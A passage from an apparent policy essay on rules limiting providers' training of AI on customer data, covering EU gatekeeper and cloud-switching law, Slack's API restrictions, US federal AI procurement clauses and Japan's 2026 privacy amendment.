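- Article 5(2) forbids a gatekeeper to combine personal data from a designated platform with data from its other services, or to use it across those services, unless the user has a specific choice and gives consent that meets the GDPR's standard.
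- Article 6(2) forbids a gatekeeper to compete with its business users by means of non-public data that they or their customers generate on the platform. It covers aggregated data, and has no exception for consent.

The Commission has enforced the first rule against Meta, which had made European users of Facebook and Instagram either consent to having their data combined for advertising or pay for a version without adverts. In April 2025, the Commission fined Meta €200 million because users had no equivalent service that used less of their data. Atlassian's customers face a similar choice when only the most expensive plan lets them withhold metadata, but the rule doesn't apply to Atlassian because it isn't a gatekeeper.

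On 18 November 2025, the European Commission opened investigations into Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure under the DMA. In June 2026 it took the preliminary view that both are important gateways even though they miss the DMA's numerical thresholds (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). It designated both on 8 December, citing their size, nearly two decades of market leadership, and proprietary features that make it hard for businesses to switch (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*).

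The companies have six months to comply, until June 2027. Foo (2026) reports in *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules* that Amazon plans to challenge the decision in court, and that Microsoft objects that the Commission ignored Google Cloud's growing power. Alongside the first two investigations, the Commission had opened a third into whether the DMA's rules work for cloud services. That question is fair, since legislators wrote many of the rules with app stores, search engines and social networks in mind.

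If Amazon decided to sell its own work tracker for recruiters, Article 6(2) would stop it from designing that product with data from the agency's tracker, which runs on AWS. The agency benefits even though it has no contract with AWS, because the rule also protects data from a business user's customers. The rule could also affect ordinary defaults. It might forbid AWS from improving its transcription service with recordings from a company that sells transcription, even if that company had never opted out.

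The agency gets no protection from the tracker's maker, which is far too small to be a gatekeeper and can still train on the notes in ways that benefit rival agencies. The rule on combining personal data probably doesn't help the candidate either, because it protects people who use the platform, and she has never used AWS.

### Making it possible to leave

A small customer's refusal carries more weight if the customer can credibly threaten to leave. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives cloud customers the right to switch providers. A contract can require at most two months' notice. The provider must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it shows that 30 days isn't technically feasible. It must hand over the customer's data in a form that other software can read, keep it available for at least another 30 days, and then erase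 it. From 12 January 2027, it can't charge for the switch.

These periods are short for an agency that may use one tracker for years, but long compared with the notice providers give of new terms. An Atlassian customer that gave two months' notice on 19 May 2026, when the new data settings were in place, and then waited the full 30 days for the move would have left on 18 August, a day after data contribution began. In the meantime it could have stopped contributing its content, but it could have stopped contributing its metadata only if it had an Enterprise plan.

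The Data Act requires the tracker's maker to export the agency's notes, but the agency would still have to retrain its staff and rebuild its workflows, and the erasure doesn't cover a model already trained on the notes. Switching also helps little if the other trackers have the same default. The right to switch would be more useful if customers could compare providers' training practices before they chose, which is where disclosure and competition law could reinforce each other.

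### Slack and the rivals' search engines

A provider can also invoke data protection to keep its customers from using other companies' AI. In May 2025, Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service, changed its API terms to bar outside developers from exporting messages in bulk or using them to train large language models. For new commercial apps outside its marketplace, Slack also cut the main method of reading past messages to one request a minute, with at most 15 messages per request.

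At that rate, an app needs about 46 days to read a million messages. The earlier limits allowed roughly 50 requests a minute, with up to 1,000 messages each, so the same task took about 20 minutes. Reuters reported in June 2025, citing The Information, that the new terms would stop companies such as Glean from storing long-term copies of Slack data. Glean sells a search engine that covers all of a company's software, so it competes with Salesforce's own AI products. Glean told customers that the change made it harder for them to use their data with the AI platform of their choice.

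Salesforce presented the restrictions as responsible handling of customer data, and that argument has some merit. A search company that copies every message creates a second store that someone could steal, and deleted messages may remain there. Slack offered a different interface that lets approved apps search messages without storing them, and it exempted apps that customers build for themselves from the restrictions.

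But the rule applied even where the customer had read about the risks and wanted the rival's product. Slack had also been less cautious about its own use of messages. In 2024, its users discovered that it trained shared models on customers' data by default, including those that recommend channels and emoji. To opt out, an administrator had to send an email. A restriction that protects customers would let them lift it, and would apply the same conditions to the provider's own AI as to other companies' AI.

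If the agency's tracker adopted Slack's rule, the agency could be left with an assistant whose maker pools its notes, and have no practical way to use one from a company that promises not to pool them. The Data Act might help, because it requires cloud providers to support customers who use several services in parallel as well as those who switch. It is unsettled whether that requirement covers a rival that continually copies everything for its search index.

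### What the US government demands of its suppliers

Large buyers can refuse to let suppliers train on their data. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-22 on how federal bodies should buy AI (Executive Office of the President, *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)*, 2025). It requires contracts to "permanently prohibit" suppliers from using non-public government inputs, or the resulting outputs, to train publicly or commercially available AI without explicit consent. Suppliers may keep government data only when reasonably necessary for the contract, and the contract must limit the risk that switching suppliers becomes too expensive. The rules apply to contracts from calls for bids issued since 30 September 2025, according to the National Law Review, and to renewals of older contracts.

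The memorandum does not cover common commercial products with embedded AI if they are widely available to the public and have substantial uses other than AI. The memorandum's example is a word processor that suggests text. A work tracker with an assistant fits this description, so a department could buy one without the ban on training applying. The memorandum is addressed to government bodies, not companies. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* points out that the government would have to amend its procurement regulations to bind contractors.

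The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has drafted a contract clause on safeguarding data in AI systems. The first version, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have applied to all contracts for AI capabilities. Suppliers objected to its breadth, its ban on foreign components and the unlimited licence it gave the government (Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*). GSA published a narrower proposal on 17 June 2026. It drops the unlimited licence and lets suppliers leave trade secrets out of their documentation (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026).

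The revised clause still forbids suppliers to train models on government data or use it commercially, and it also requires them to report incidents within 72 hours. PubKGroup reports that the clause defines separate roles for the model's developer, the operator, the integrator and the service provider, and makes the main contractor pass the relevant duties on to each. A department would therefore not have to find out for itself who was in the chain, which the recruitment agency cannot do. But the proposal, like the memorandum, has an exception for embedded commercial products.

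European public bodies can use the EU's model contractual clauses for buying AI, which allow the supplier to use the buyer's data only to perform the contract unless the two agree otherwise. The clauses are voluntary, so a municipality has to know about them and have enough bargaining power to insist on them.

### Whether small customers benefit

Big buyers' terms could spread to other customers if a supplier found it cheaper to offer everyone the same terms than to run two versions of a product. Something like this has happened with access to models, where OpenAI and Anthropic by default do not train on API data, whether the customer is a single programmer or a bank. Large companies' fears for their secrets are probably part of the reason, though neither developer's terms prove it. The GSA clause could have a similar effect further along the supply chain, since a cloud host that has built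 a service that does not train on customer data for one contractor could offer it to others at little extra cost.

Providers of work software mostly protect some customers' data more than others'. They can exclude one customer's data from a pool by changing a setting, so they can make a promise to the government without extending it to anyone else. Atlassian and Vercel both give their largest customers' data more protection by default.

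These exceptions shift the burden onto the customers left in the pool. Suppose a tracker holds ten million notes, six million of them from 40 large customers. If those customers negotiate an exemption, the pool shrinks to four million notes, and the share supplied by an agency with 20,000 notes rises from 0.2% to 0.5%. The tracker's maker also has a stronger reason to keep the smaller customers from leaving, because it has no other notes to train on.

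A government could protect smaller customers by buying only from companies that offer every customer the same choice about training. Its contracts would become more expensive, since it would be paying for other customers' protection, and some suppliers would decline to bid. Small customers can also act together, as Denmark's municipalities did with Google. A trade body for recruitment agencies could ask for a standard contract that bans training on notes about candidates, though it would be negotiating without the pressure of a regulator's deadline.

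### Japan's exception for statistics and AI

Japan will require less consent and more public disclosure. Its parliament passed changes to the country's privacy law on 10 July 2026, with votes from the governing coalition and two opposition parties, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development* (2026). The main provisions will take effect by July 2028.

Passing personal data to another company ordinarily requires consent under Japanese law, which has no equivalent of the legitimate interests basis for such transfers. Companies that prepare statistics for several customers have worked within a narrow exception for processors. Watanabe (2026) explains in *統計データ作成サービスと個人情報保護法* that regulators' guidance bars a processor from mixing different customers' records or matching people across them, but allows it to total each customer's data separately and add up the results.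 If three agencies had 12 injured engineers out of 400, 9 out of 300 and 10 out of 500, the maker of the tracker they use could publish a figure of 31 out of 1,200, but couldn't check whether the same engineer appeared twice.

Japan's amended Act on the Protection of Personal Information lets a company pass on personal data without consent if the data is used solely for "statistical creation". A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026) says this includes AI training, if the risk to individuals is low and the regulator's rules cover the activity. Nakazaki's *Japan's APPI amendment bill would open narrow lane for some AI uses* calls the new concept "not a free pass". Both the company and the recipient must publish who they are and what they intend to do, and must record in writing that they are relying on the exception. The recipient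 may use the data only for the published purpose and can't pass it on. The result must describe trends in the data, not individuals.

A model that scored each candidate would fall outside the exception. Training an assistant to write better summaries is harder to classify, and much depends on rules that the regulator has yet to write. Watanabe read the bill to mean that a provider can't reuse data it received for one set of statistics to train its own AI or improve its own service. The maker would have to declare the training in advance and the agency would have to join in the declaration, which gives the agency a veto, unlike a default that applies until someone changes it.

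The candidate has no such veto. Watanabe (2026) reports in *令和８年改正個人情報保護法案 国会審議状況のご報告* that the fiercest dispute in parliament was over medical histories, which companies could share under the exception even with names and addresses attached. In Japan, the agency could hand over the remark about the candidate's back with her name if the maker's project qualified, whereas in Europe that remark would be the hardest part of her file to use for training.

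The law is stricter about processors that exceed their instructions. Until now, Japan has relied mainly on customers to supervise them. The Personal Information Protection Commission (2026) said in its reform plan, *個人情報保護法 いわゆる３年ごと見直しの制度改正方針*, that this supervision often fails and that some processors had used data for their own ends. The law now forbids such use directly, so the regulator can act against the tracker's maker even if the agency has noticed nothing.

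The regulator will also be able to impose financial penalties for the first time, for breaches including unlawful sharing and breaking the conditions of the new exception. A penalty requires that the breach affected more than 1,000 people and caused significant harm, and that the company failed to take reasonable care and received money or other consideration for what it did. The penalty corresponds to what the company received. This works against a company that sells candidates' notes, but a maker that secretly used them to improve its own assistant might have received no payment that the regulator could take away.
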